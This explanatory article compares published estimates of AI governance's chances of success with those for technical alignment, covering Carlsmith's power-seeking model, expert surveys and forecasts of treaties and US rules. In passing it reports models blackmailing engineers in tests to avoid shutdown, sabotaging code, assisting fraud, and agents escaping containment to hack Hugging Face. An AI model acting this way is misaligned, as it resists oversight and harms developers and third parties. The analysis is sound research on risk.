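# Do estimates of AI governance's chances of success exist that can be compared with those for technical alignment?

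## What would make an estimate for governance comparable with one for technical alignment?

Technical alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. AI governance means the laws, treaties, standards and company commitments that shape how people build and use AI, and the work of bringing them about. Much of the interest in both fields comes from concern about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and in particular about AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently take control from humanity against its will. People who compare the two fields often quote a probability that alignment will be solved. They rarely have a similar number for governance, and when they do find one, it usually measures something other than governance's chance of success.

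In theory, the line between technical alignment and governance is fairly clear. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) says technical alignment is traditionally defined as a system's capacity to carry out its operator's intentions faithfully, and objects that a system can do this and still harm the public. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) excludes policy research from its scope and calls technical solutions necessary but not sufficient for overall safety.

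Technical work addresses failures such as blackmail. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits that failure as a problem to fix through training.

One example in governance is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect at the start of 2026. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026), the largest developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing risks and then follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

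The comparison matters for deciding where the next researcher or dollar should go. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* addresses that decision unusually directly. It asked blog readers with experience in AI alignment to value a long list of options, including think tanks and journalists, in units of one extra technical alignment researcher, and kept 50 responses. The median respondent valued one extra researcher as much as about $125,000 given to a good grantmaker. The author recommends using the results only as a very rough starting point.

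### Four kinds of number

"The chances of success" can mean at least four things, and most of the confusion comes from swapping one for another.

An outcome probability is the chance of a final result, such as no AI takeover, whatever the cause. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in a later revision, cites an average forecast from the prediction platform Metaculus of a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about 3 of those 5 percentage points coming from AI. This figure doesn't measure the success of either governance or technical alignment, because good research, good laws, or AI systems that were never very dangerous could each have kept it low.

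An adoption probability is the chance that a given rule or agreement comes into force by a given date. The nearest technical equivalent is the chance that a given technique works by a given date.

A conditional effect is how much the risk would differ if a policy or technique were in place. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge AI risks in two scenarios, one with business as usual and one in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The average probability of a catastrophe from AI misalignment by 2030 was 9% in the second scenario, 8 percentage points lower than under business as usual. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates a conditional effect from a model in which an AI company splits its computing power among capability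 research, safety research and customers over a dangerous 18-month period. Moving computing power from customers to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% and reduces the services customers receive in that period by 11.5%. Gan says that this is a scenario built from risk judgments, not an estimate of the real probability.

A marginal estimate is how much the risk would change with a stated amount of extra money or labour. Solvability, the share of a problem that people expect a doubling of resources to solve, is a related but coarser measure. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* gives a simple marginal estimate. It assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 people would cut existential risk by 20 percentage points, that returns grow with the logarithm of the workforce, and that about 350 people work in the field now. One more person then reduces the risk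 by roughly 0.20 / (ln 100,000 × 350), or 49 millionths, which is about half a basis point (a basis point is 0.01 percentage points). If growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 instead cuts the risk by 10 percentage points, with each added person contributing equally, the estimate falls to 10 millionths. The post describes its models as extremely naive, and it covers AI safety careers in general, so it does not isolate technical work.

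An average estimate is easy to mistake for a marginal one. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* divides the effect of the whole field by the number of researchers, 2,500 in its median case. If returns diminish, the next researcher adds less than that average. The next researcher's effect also depends on who would otherwise have taken the job. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* includes this as a separate input, though its author warns that several of the inputs are probably wrong.

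With invented figures, the four look like this for each kind of work:

| Kind of number | Governance | Technical alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome probability | 90% chance of no AI takeover by 2050 | The same 90%, since both fields share one outcome |
| Adoption probability | 10% chance that a treaty on frontier AI is in force by 2035 | 50% chance that a training method passes agreed tests by 2035 |
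| Conditional effect | Takeover risk is 5 points lower if states obey the treaty | Takeover risk is 4 points lower if all frontier companies use the method |
| Marginal estimate | $10 million more for treaty work lowers the risk by 2 basis points | $10 million more for research lowers the risk by 3 basis points |

### From extra work to lower risk

Only the bottom row answers the donor's question. To see how the other rows feed into it, follow what has to happen after the money arrives. Extra governance work has to make a rule more likely, companies or states have to comply with the rule, and compliance has to reduce the risk. As a product:

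> Fall in risk from extra governance work = [P(rule adopted, with the extra work) − P(rule adopted, without it)] × P(compliance, given adoption) × [P(takeover, without an obeyed rule) − P(takeover, with one)]

Technical work has a chain of the same shape:

> Fall in risk from extra technical work = [P(technique works, with the extra work) − P(technique works, without it)] × P(companies use it, given that it works) × [P(takeover, without the technique in use) − P(takeover, with it)]

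An adoption probability is one of the two terms in the first bracket, a conditional effect is the last bracket, and the whole product is the marginal estimate. The outcome probability sums over every way the world could go, so it does not appear in the formula. For simplicity, the formula assumes that a rule nobody obeys changes nothing and that the extra work affects adoption but not compliance. The second assumption fails if an advocate gets a law passed by severely weakening its enforcement.

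SB 53 illustrates why the later links need their own numbers. California adopted the law, so the first link is certain, but compliance is disputed. OpenAI's framework under the law commits it to giving each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that the company released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers, while OpenAI told Forlini and Nolan that it is confident it complies. If informed people cannot agree on whether a company obeyed a law after the fact, a forecast of compliance will be unreliable.

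A law can be in force, with everyone obeying it, and still miss an event of roughly the type that worried its supporters. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law may still do some good more slowly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for future policy, and notes that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. An estimate of SB 53's direct effect on takeover risk would leave out any such indirect effects.

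Technical alignment can fail at the same steps. A technique can solve the problem it was tested on without removing the wider risk. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports four failures beyond the earlier blackmail cases, including models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud. It is also uncertain whether companies would use a technique that works. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades cover safety practice in general, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a company with poor safety practices would adopt a particular method, but they give reason to doubt that a published solution would reach every frontier model.

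Hardly anyone has used real judgments to estimate the steps in these chains. *The Economics of p(doom)* also breaks AI risk into a product of steps, and reports that there were no known expert estimates for the individual steps.

### Why 10% and 50% cannot be ranked

Suppose someone believes there is a 10% chance of a treaty and a 50% chance that alignment is solved, and concludes that alignment research is the better thing to fund. Whether that follows depends on quantities the two headline figures leave out. The invented cases below use the same headline figures, later links and budget of $10 million, and differ only in how much the money changes each probability.

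| | Treaty | Alignment technique |
|---|---|---|
| Headline probability | 10% | 50% |
| Compliance, or use by companies | 80% | 60% |
| Fall in takeover risk if obeyed, or used | 15 points | 10 points |
| Case A: $10 million raises the headline by | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| Case A: resulting fall in risk | 12 basis points | 3 basis points |
| Case B: $10 million raises the headline by | 0.1 points | 2 points |
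| Case B: resulting fall in risk | 1.2 basis points | 12 basis points |

The treaty money does four times as much good in case A, and the research money does ten times as much in case B, even though the headline probabilities are the same in both. A 10% chance of a treaty might be low because few people have tried, in which case a little effort could raise it a lot, or because the great powers will refuse to sign whatever anyone does. The 50% could likewise describe a field where the next grant decides the outcome, or one where the outcome depends on how hard the problem turns out to be and money makes little difference.

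### Five tests for a pair of estimates

An estimate for governance is comparable with one for technical alignment when both use the same outcome, deadline, baseline and unit of effort, and when each comes with a stated assumption about the other kind of work. These conditions are hard to meet, and the published figures show the problems that arise without them.

Both estimates have to concern the same outcome, because "catastrophe" covers a wide range. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at 1 million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to institutions. They note that forecasting tournaments with a far stricter threshold, about 800 million deaths in one case, produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same year, 2030. A policy that looks effective against $100 billion losses may do little to prevent an AI takeover.

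The choice of deadline alone can reverse the ranking of governance and technical alignment. A treaty that takes eight years to negotiate would come too late for a 2030 deadline but might help a great deal with a 2050 one, while a training method could be in use within months. The Metaculus forecast runs to 2100, the expert panel's runs to 2030, and Gan's period begins whenever AI reaches a certain level of coding ability.

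The size of a reduction in risk depends on the baseline, the level of risk from which the reduction starts. In Gan's model, the same shift of computing power to safety lowers the risk by 24 points, from 75% to 51%, or by 11 points, from 25% to 14%, if the starting risk is lower. If one converts the probabilities into accumulated hazard, using H = −ln(1 − p), the shift removes a little under half of the hazard in both cases. So a pessimist and an optimist who agree about what the research achieves would report effects that differ by about a factor of two. Comparing the pessimist's figure for governance with the optimist's figure for technical alignment would give governance a large advantage that came only from the difference in baselines. Companies already have a version of this problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that frontier developers increasingly express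 risk as a difference from a baseline, but they choose different baselines, and total risk can rise gradually without anyone detecting it.

Effort needs a common unit, either dollars or years of work by people of similar skill, and the result of that effort needs a definition that two people would read the same way. The grantmaking survey had a common unit but struggled to define the result. One option was to improve US AI policy by "5 percentage points", which meant moving the centre of the range of possible policies from the 50th to the 55th percentile of goodness, by the respondent's own standard. In the results, this was worth about as much as 13 technical AI academics. One commenter on the survey found that implausibly low for a government that can bind all the leading labs. Another thought that almost any clarification of the 5% would change the answer greatly. The option also assumes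 the improvement happens and doesn't say what it would cost, so the survey measures how much respondents value better policy but not how much improvement a dollar of policy work buys.

People most often skip the remaining condition, an assumption about the other kind of work. A treaty's value depends on whether alignment research is going well, and a technique's value depends partly on whether anything obliges companies to use it. Saeri and colleagues asked about "pragmatic mitigations", which combine the two. They kept the description short on purpose and accept that different experts may have imagined different policy packages, so nobody can split the 8-point reduction between laws and laboratory work. Gan's 24-point reduction also depends on both. In the model, safety research produces the reduction, but a regulator decides how the company divides its computing power. A governance advocate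 could credit all 24 points to the regulation by assuming that the research is productive, and an alignment researcher could credit them all to the research by assuming that the regulator acts. Adding the two claims would count the reduction twice.

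## What do the published figures for technical alignment measure?

There are many published figures for AI risk, but very few are about technical alignment in particular. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, an incomplete list that the research group last updated in December 2023, has 25 entries. All of them give the probability of a bad outcome, and none gives the chance that alignment research will succeed. Only six specify how much effort people make to prevent the outcome, and five of those refer to safety work in general and one to regulation. Subtracting any of the other 19 from 100% gives the probability that the bad outcome doesn't happen, not the chance that alignment goes well.

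### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that misaligned AI systems seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, split the path to catastrophe into six steps, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities. The paper includes this working, so readers can see how much of the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe has nothing to do with alignment research.

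| Step | Probability | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power become feasible | 65% | Progress in AI |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | How useful such systems are |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Technical difficulty, and what makes deployment attractive |
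| 4. Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Competition, caution, regulation |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Society's ability to contain the damage |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | How good a future run by such systems would be |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps gives about 5%. Using his low and high guesses instead gives a range from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new values for the steps. According to AI Impacts, the alignment researcher Nate Soares used the same model and arrived at 77%.

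A 5% risk leaves a 95% chance of avoiding this catastrophe. Multiplying out the branches puts about half of that chance, 48 percentage points, in worlds where the systems are infeasible or nobody has a strong reason to build them. Another 31 points belong to worlds where safe systems are not much harder to build than unsafe ones. Nearly all of the remaining 16 belong to worlds where alignment was hard but people avoided or contained the damage. Someone who now regards the first two steps as certain but keeps Carlsmith's other four numbers would get a risk of 9.9%, almost double the original, without changing their opinion about alignment or governance.

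Step 3 looks like the technical step, but its 60% chance of being false partly reflects governance, so it isn't a probability of technical success. Carlsmith counts a system as safe in practice if it doesn't seek power in the circumstances it actually meets, so limits on what it can do and where it runs help as much as better training does. Carlsmith also expects regulation, liability and public backlash to make doubtful systems less attractive to deploy.

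Steps 4 and 5 depend on much more than technical alignment. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to give warning before a trillion-dollar one, and expects companies to have strong reasons to prevent it. But he is pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change. If serious accidents happen, product recalls, new laws and international agreements could still stop them from growing into a permanent loss of control.

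Because the six numbers multiply, halving any one of them halves the total. Research that cut step 3 from 40% to 20% would lower the risk by about 2.6 points, and so would regulation that cut step 4 from 65% to 32.5%. Nobody can use the model to rank the two without estimating how much effort each halving would take. The calculation also assumes that changing one probability leaves the others unchanged. If research solves the easier cases first, the hardest cases will remain. Accidents are probably also harder to contain in those cases, so the later probabilities would go up.

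### What a quoted risk already includes

Carlsmith gives reasons for each number, but most quoted figures come without them. In a discussion under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019), readers try to work out what such a figure is conditional on. The post, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is about amplification, a training method that combines many calls to a weak AI model into a better judgment and then trains the model to reach that judgment directly.

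Wei Dai, one of the commenters, had collected several estimates of AI risk and thought them all too optimistic. Another commenter, Ofer, replied that the estimates all included futures in which governance saves the world, so an optimistic estimate was not evidence that the world could do without governance. Christiano then estimated about a 50% chance that "we'd be fine without any kind of coordination".

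Wei Dai asked Christiano what the number meant. He wanted to know whether it assumed no coordination until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, or none ever. He also asked whether it covered only misalignment or also dangerous technologies that AI might speed up, and whether "fine" meant mere survival or something close to the best possible future. Christiano did not answer in the thread.

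The missing answers matter to anyone who wants to estimate the value of governance from these figures. AI Impacts also lists a 2019 estimate from Christiano that failure to align AI makes the future 10% worse in expectation. Subtracting this from the 50% chance of not being fine without coordination would not show that coordination is worth 40 points, because the 10% is an expected loss of value from misalignment alone, while the 50% is the probability of an outcome nobody defined.

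Ofer's correction also weakens the case made by advocates of technical research. If a 10% risk estimate already assumes a reasonable regulatory response, they can't use it to show that alignment research will be enough by itself. Ofer suggested asking researchers a narrower question, whether competitive aligned AI would exist in ten years if there were no governance interventions. Ofer also suspected that published estimates lean optimistic, because organisations with a broad audience might not publish a very alarming one.

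In the same thread, Ofer quoted an interview in which Christiano argued that early alignment research is valuable partly because it would show whether the world needs a drastic policy response. Wei Dai doubted this because research might stall for other reasons than the problem being too hard, such as a wrong approach or starting too early, and optimists could stay optimistic until it was too late. If Christiano is right, some of the benefit of alignment research comes through governance, and anyone giving an estimate for technical work has to say whether it includes that benefit.

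### Forecasts of technical success

Some figures are about technical success itself. Ofer quoted Christiano's 2017 view that there was perhaps as much as a 50% chance that amplification could eventually train safe, state-of-the-art agents. Ofer was more pessimistic, and gave more detailed estimates of how much longer OpenAI would take to build an aligned AGI with a narrow version of amplification than to build AGI as fast as possible. Ofer gave a 5% chance that it would take at most twice as long, a 30% chance that it would take at most ten times as long, and a 60% chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long.

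That estimate covers only the extra time a technique takes, but it still bears on governance. A company will probably use a technique that doubles its development time only if something holds its rivals back. Ofer likewise thought amplification would need governance to complement it.

*AI safety and timelines*, an April 2022 essay from the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that forecasters gave a 10% chance that the control problem would be solved before the first AGI. The control problem includes alignment and other ways of keeping an AI system in check, such as restricting its actions. By October 2024, the Metaculus forecast had fallen to 1%.

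The forecast could have fallen because AGI seemed closer, even if forecasters didn't think alignment had become harder. The question is whether a solution will come before an early, "weak" form of AGI. A treaty that delayed AGI by ten years would therefore raise the forecast even if researchers worked no better than before. Forecasters who expect such a treaty should give a higher answer, so this figure, too, depends partly on expectations about governance.

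The Metaculus question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* concerns the alignment of superintelligence and has a deadline of 30 June 2027. In June 2026, the forecast from 218 people was 1%. Everyone will know whether OpenAI made the announcement, but an announcement is a poor measure of whether the problem has been solved, since OpenAI could announce a solution that doesn't work or another laboratory could solve the problem.

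### With and without the work

AI Impacts lists one clear estimate of how much AI safety efforts change the risk. In 2019 the researcher Adam Gleave put the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm at 60–70% without those efforts, 30–40% with a median level of effort, and 10–20% in the best case. Going from no effort to the median level therefore lowers his estimate by about 30 percentage points. The list doesn't separate laboratory work from policy work within those efforts or give a budget for the three levels.

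Governance has a near-equivalent. In 2023 Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, gave an 80% chance that humanity does not survive the next 50 years, and more than 90% without a major international effort to regulate how people use AI. The gap of 10 points looks like the effect of regulation, but it understates it, because the 80% already averages over worlds with and without the effort. If p is the chance that the effort happens, and the risk without it is taken as exactly 90%, then:

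> 80% = p × (risk with regulation) + (1 − p) × 90%

> Effect of regulation = 90% − (risk with regulation) = 10 points ÷ p

If Critch thought the effort had a 50% chance of happening, the two published numbers would imply that regulation lowers the risk by 20 percentage points. If Critch thought it had a 25% chance, they would imply a reduction of 40 points. Regulation's effect if adopted therefore can't be calculated without the probability of adoption.

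### Research years per dollar

The closest thing to a marginal estimate for technical work alone comes from models built for the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) use these models to evaluate seven programmes that try to bring people into the field, such as a university student group and a workshop at a machine-learning conference.

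Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year. One such year is 2,000 hours of work, done now and at peak productivity, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. The topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Other work counts for more or less according to weights:

> Research years per participant = role × ability × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

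The integral runs over 60 years, and a programme's benefit is the total with it minus the total without it. In the simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Each would work for 58 years, on a relevant topic with the programme and an irrelevant one without it. That gives 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 research years per million dollars.

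With realistic inputs, the student group yields 140 research years per million dollars and stipends for undergraduate researchers yield 340, compared with 170 for paying a talented scientist directly. These results depend heavily on the weights. One scientist paid for one year counts as 84 research years, because the modellers assume ten times the average ability and a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Adjusting for productivity, people leaving the field and a 20% yearly discount on later research cuts the figure for stipends from 18,000 to 340.

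*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes its assumptions as first-pass guesses. The last adjustments reduce the estimates for the student programmes by broadly similar factors, so the ranking of the programmes is more reliable than the absolute numbers. The ranking is little help in a comparison with governance, which would depend only on the absolute numbers.

Neither evaluation covers a policy programme, and the unit could not be used to value one, because a year spent drafting legislation contains no technical research and so scores zero. Someone could define a similar unit for policy staff, with weights for skill and for the importance of the bill, and its guesses would not have to be more speculative than those behind the existing unit.

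### How large the technical lead is

None of these figures passes all five tests.

| Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Baseline | Unit of effort | Assumption about governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith: 5% risk | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | None | Expected response included |
| Christiano: 50% fine | Undefined | None | None | None | No coordination |
| Metaculus: 1% for the control problem | Problem solved | Arrival of weak AGI | None | None | Whatever forecasters expect |
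| Gleave: about 30 points | "Significant risk of harm" | None | 60–70% | "Median" effort, no cost | Not stated |
| Student group: 140 research years | Research done, not risk | 60 years, discounted | Same students without the programme | $1 million | None |

Technical alignment has no more outcome probabilities than governance, because Carlsmith's 5% applies equally to both. The two have about the same number of estimates of conditional effects, with Gleave and Critch each giving one rough pair of numbers. Technical work has a few forecasts of its own success, but the Metaculus one varies with the pace of AI development.

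Technical alignment's clearest lead over governance is in estimates of what money buys, but these cover only the first steps from extra work to lower risk. A donor with $1 million can look up a guess at how much research a student group would produce. The Center for AI Safety's models don't estimate any of the later steps. The simple marginal estimates that do reach risk, such as a reduction of 49 millionths per extra worker, count people across all of AI safety, so connecting them to research years would require another guess.

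## How likely do forecasters think binding rules and international agreements are?

Most existing estimates for AI governance are probabilities that a measure will be adopted. Since 2023, forecasting platforms and prediction markets have run more than a dozen questions about AI laws, treaties and agencies, with forecasts ranging from 1% to over 70%. Part of that range comes from different deadlines, but much of it comes from differences in how each question defines a rule.

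The figures also come from different groups of forecasters. Metaculus combines the predictions of volunteers. People bet play money on Manifold and real money on Polymarket, where a price of 9 cents for a contract that pays $1 implies a probability of about 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts alongside "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records.

### A treaty between the United States and China

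Metaculus has two nearly identical questions about a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". In October 2024, forecasters gave a 20% chance for 2030 on *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*. At about the same time, they gave 35% on *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, which only requires both countries to sign. Both values were lower in autumn 2025, according to the most recent figures on Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* page.

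| What has to happen | Source and date | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries are party to a treaty | Metaculus, October 2024 | – | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Same | Metaculus, July 2025 | – | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Same | Metaculus, autumn 2025 | 22 | 16% | 25% | – |
| Both countries have signed a treaty | Metaculus, late 2024 | – | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| Same | Metaculus, January 2025 | 19 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
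| Same | Metaculus, autumn 2025 | 26 | 26% | 40% | 50% |

It makes sense for the second set to be higher, because a government signs a treaty to show that it intends to join, and usually becomes a party only after ratifying it at home. In US law, according to the blog post *Treaties Don't Exist*, an agreement is a treaty only if two-thirds of the Senate approves it. The US and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. An AI treaty with the same history would count as a success on one Metaculus question but as a failure on the other for thirty years.

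Ratification doesn't fully explain the size of the gap, though. In late 2024, forecasters gave a 58% chance that both countries would sign a treaty by 2035, but only a 37% chance that both would be party to one by 2040. That implies at least a 21% chance that both sign by 2035 but aren't both party to a treaty five years later. By autumn 2025, forecasters gave a 26% chance of signing by 2030 and a 25% chance of joining by 2035, so the minimum had fallen to 1%, even though the Senate's rules had not changed. With about 20 people on each question, a few newcomers or a few people who never updated their forecasts could produce a swing of that size.

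The "party to" figures are safer to use because they changed less and describe a binding treaty. They imply a chance of about one in six by 2030 and one in four by 2035.

Even then, the treaty might do very little. A pact that only required the two governments to report large training runs to each other would "monitor" AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, proposes a much stricter treaty. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations, a threshold that several existing models already exceed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and states would track AI chips to check compliance. Scher and colleagues say the political will for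 such an agreement does not yet exist. Metaculus would count either treaty, so weak treaties could account for almost all of a forecaster's 16%.

The question's wording is also ambiguous. *Treaties Don't Exist* points out that no universal definition separates a treaty from an "agreement" or an "accord". If two presidents agreed to inspections without seeking the Senate's approval, reasonable people could disagree about how to resolve the question.

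During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), gives the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

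Neither the channel nor the dialogue controls or monitors AI development, so neither would settle the Metaculus questions. They might make a treaty more likely by giving officials practice working together. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects the talks to take at least one to two years and doesn't expect them to produce a single arms-control treaty. If that is right, cooperation could grow a good deal and both treaty questions could still resolve "no".

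### Agencies and moratoriums

Forecasters think a new international body is more likely than a treaty. The Metaculus question *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* resolves yes only if at least three G7 countries take part, but it doesn't require China. The forecast was 46% in September 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025), and 40% by October. Two readings from summer 2026 give 35% with 86 forecasters and 49% with 90. The 49% is probably the later one, since the number of forecasters on a question normally only grows. The values are too close together to show a clear trend.

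A new organisation has better odds than a treaty partly because it need not have power over any company. That doesn't explain the forecast for Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023). The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and an AI version would be far harder to create than a discussion forum. Yet in December 2024, 69 forecasters gave a 50% chance that such an agency would be created before 2030. The middle half of their answers ran from 20% to 65%, so they may have been picturing quite different agencies.

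Some of the chance of an agreement depends on an AI-related disaster happening first. Metaculus lists such disasters among the main reasons to expect the G7 organisation, and opposition from the US government among the main reasons not to. But on another question on the *Forecasting AI Futures* page, 34 forecasters gave a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than 1 million people before 2050.

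The main forecast for a ban on further development is from Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, where traders in March 2026 put the chance at 23% by the end of 2033. For the market to resolve yes, governments must halt frontier training above some threshold, or limit it tightly enough to prevent human-level AI, and they must back this with real enforcement, such as inspections, chip controls or sanctions. Either the US, China, the EU and the UK must all adopt the ban, or a smaller coalition must adopt it and commit to enforcing it against everyone else.

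This price is hard to reconcile with the Metaculus figures. A moratorium is much more demanding than a treaty that monitors AI development, but the market gives a moratorium a 23% chance by 2034, while Metaculus gives a treaty 25% by 2035. These estimates could both be right if a coalition without China were quite likely to impose a moratorium, or if nearly every treaty turned out to be a moratorium. It is more likely that the market's estimate is too high. Only nine people had traded in it, and correcting the price would mean tying up play money until 2033.

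A second Manifold market has a similar problem. In March 2026 it gave a 9% chance that the US and China would sign an agreement before 2027 to restrict frontier research because of extinction risk. If Metaculus' 26% chance of signing any treaty were spread evenly over the years to 2030, only 5 or 6 percentage points would fall in the rest of 2026, even though that forecast is for a much weaker agreement.

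### Rules from Washington

The best-supported forecast is from Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, where 820 people in July 2026 gave a 21% chance of such a law or order during 2026. To count, it must put at least one new safety requirement on a private company that develops or deploys AI models, such as a risk assessment, incident reporting or limits on access. A matching Manifold market, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, reproduces these criteria.

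According to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*, Polymarket traders put the chance of such a bill at 9% on 3 June 2026, after about $99,000 of trading in total. This is lower than the Metaculus forecast, probably in part because executive orders don't count on Polymarket. But a fairly trivial law could count, such as one that stopped AI systems from interacting with customers in some setting, even if it did nothing about AI takeover.

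Forecasts are higher when the deadline is further away. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) showed a 35% chance of a federal law, regulation or executive order mandating safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, the end of President Trump's term. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a 1% chance in December 2025, with 25 days left, of substantive federal AI legislation before 2026.

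The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of its expert panel, LEAP, that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, the UK or the EU would, for safety reasons, limit an AI system's first release to the public. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Forecasters who expected such a limit early pointed out that Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model voluntarily, which they took as evidence that AI had reached dangerous capabilities. Those who expected it late thought that voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

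Two days after the survey closed, the US government used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This was probably the most forceful action any Western government had taken on a frontier model, but it didn't count because the question concerned initial releases and Anthropic had already released both models.

It would not have counted on most of the other questions either.

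| What has to happen | Deadline | Probability | Source and date | Forecasters | Does the June directive count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A federal law or executive order puts a new safety requirement on an AI company | End of 2026 | 21% | Metaculus, July 2026 | 820 | No, it is neither a law nor an executive order |
| A federal bill restricting AI training, release or use, or requiring human oversight, becomes law | End of 2026 | 9% | ClearMarket, June 2026 | – | No, it is not a bill |
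| A federal law, regulation or order mandates safety checks for AI models | 20 January 2029 | 35% | Metaculus, August 2025 | – | Probably not, since it restricted access |
| The US, UK or EU restricts an initial release on safety grounds | 2030 | 50% | Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | – | No, the models were already out |
| The US takes binding action against another US company's model, or another Anthropic one | End of 2026 | 52% | Manifold, after 12 June 2026 | 23 | It is the right kind of action, but a different model must be involved |

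RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) is the question that sounds closest to what happened. It covers export controls on frontier AI implemented before the end of July 2026, but they must apply broadly, and a measure aimed at a single company does not qualify.

### Whether the events of 2026 moved the forecasts

Forecasts of federal action fell in the first half of the year, mostly before the two events that might explain the drop, the June executive order and the action against Anthropic. The Polymarket price fell from 30% on 11 May (Orrery, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*) to 13% by 30 May (Miller 2026, *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*). The market had only about $1,900 of liquidity in May, so a few modest bets could have moved the price this much without any news.

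Asia Society describes the executive order as the start of a classified process for evaluating models, focused on cybersecurity, and calls it "voluntary, contested, and incomplete". A mandatory version would probably have resolved the Metaculus question as "yes". Metaculus lists the "watered down" order as a reason for lower odds. The matching Manifold market was at 26% in May, and Metaculus was at 21% in July. This difference is consistent with a small fall after the order, but the platforms have different users, and the Manifold market had only 34 traders.

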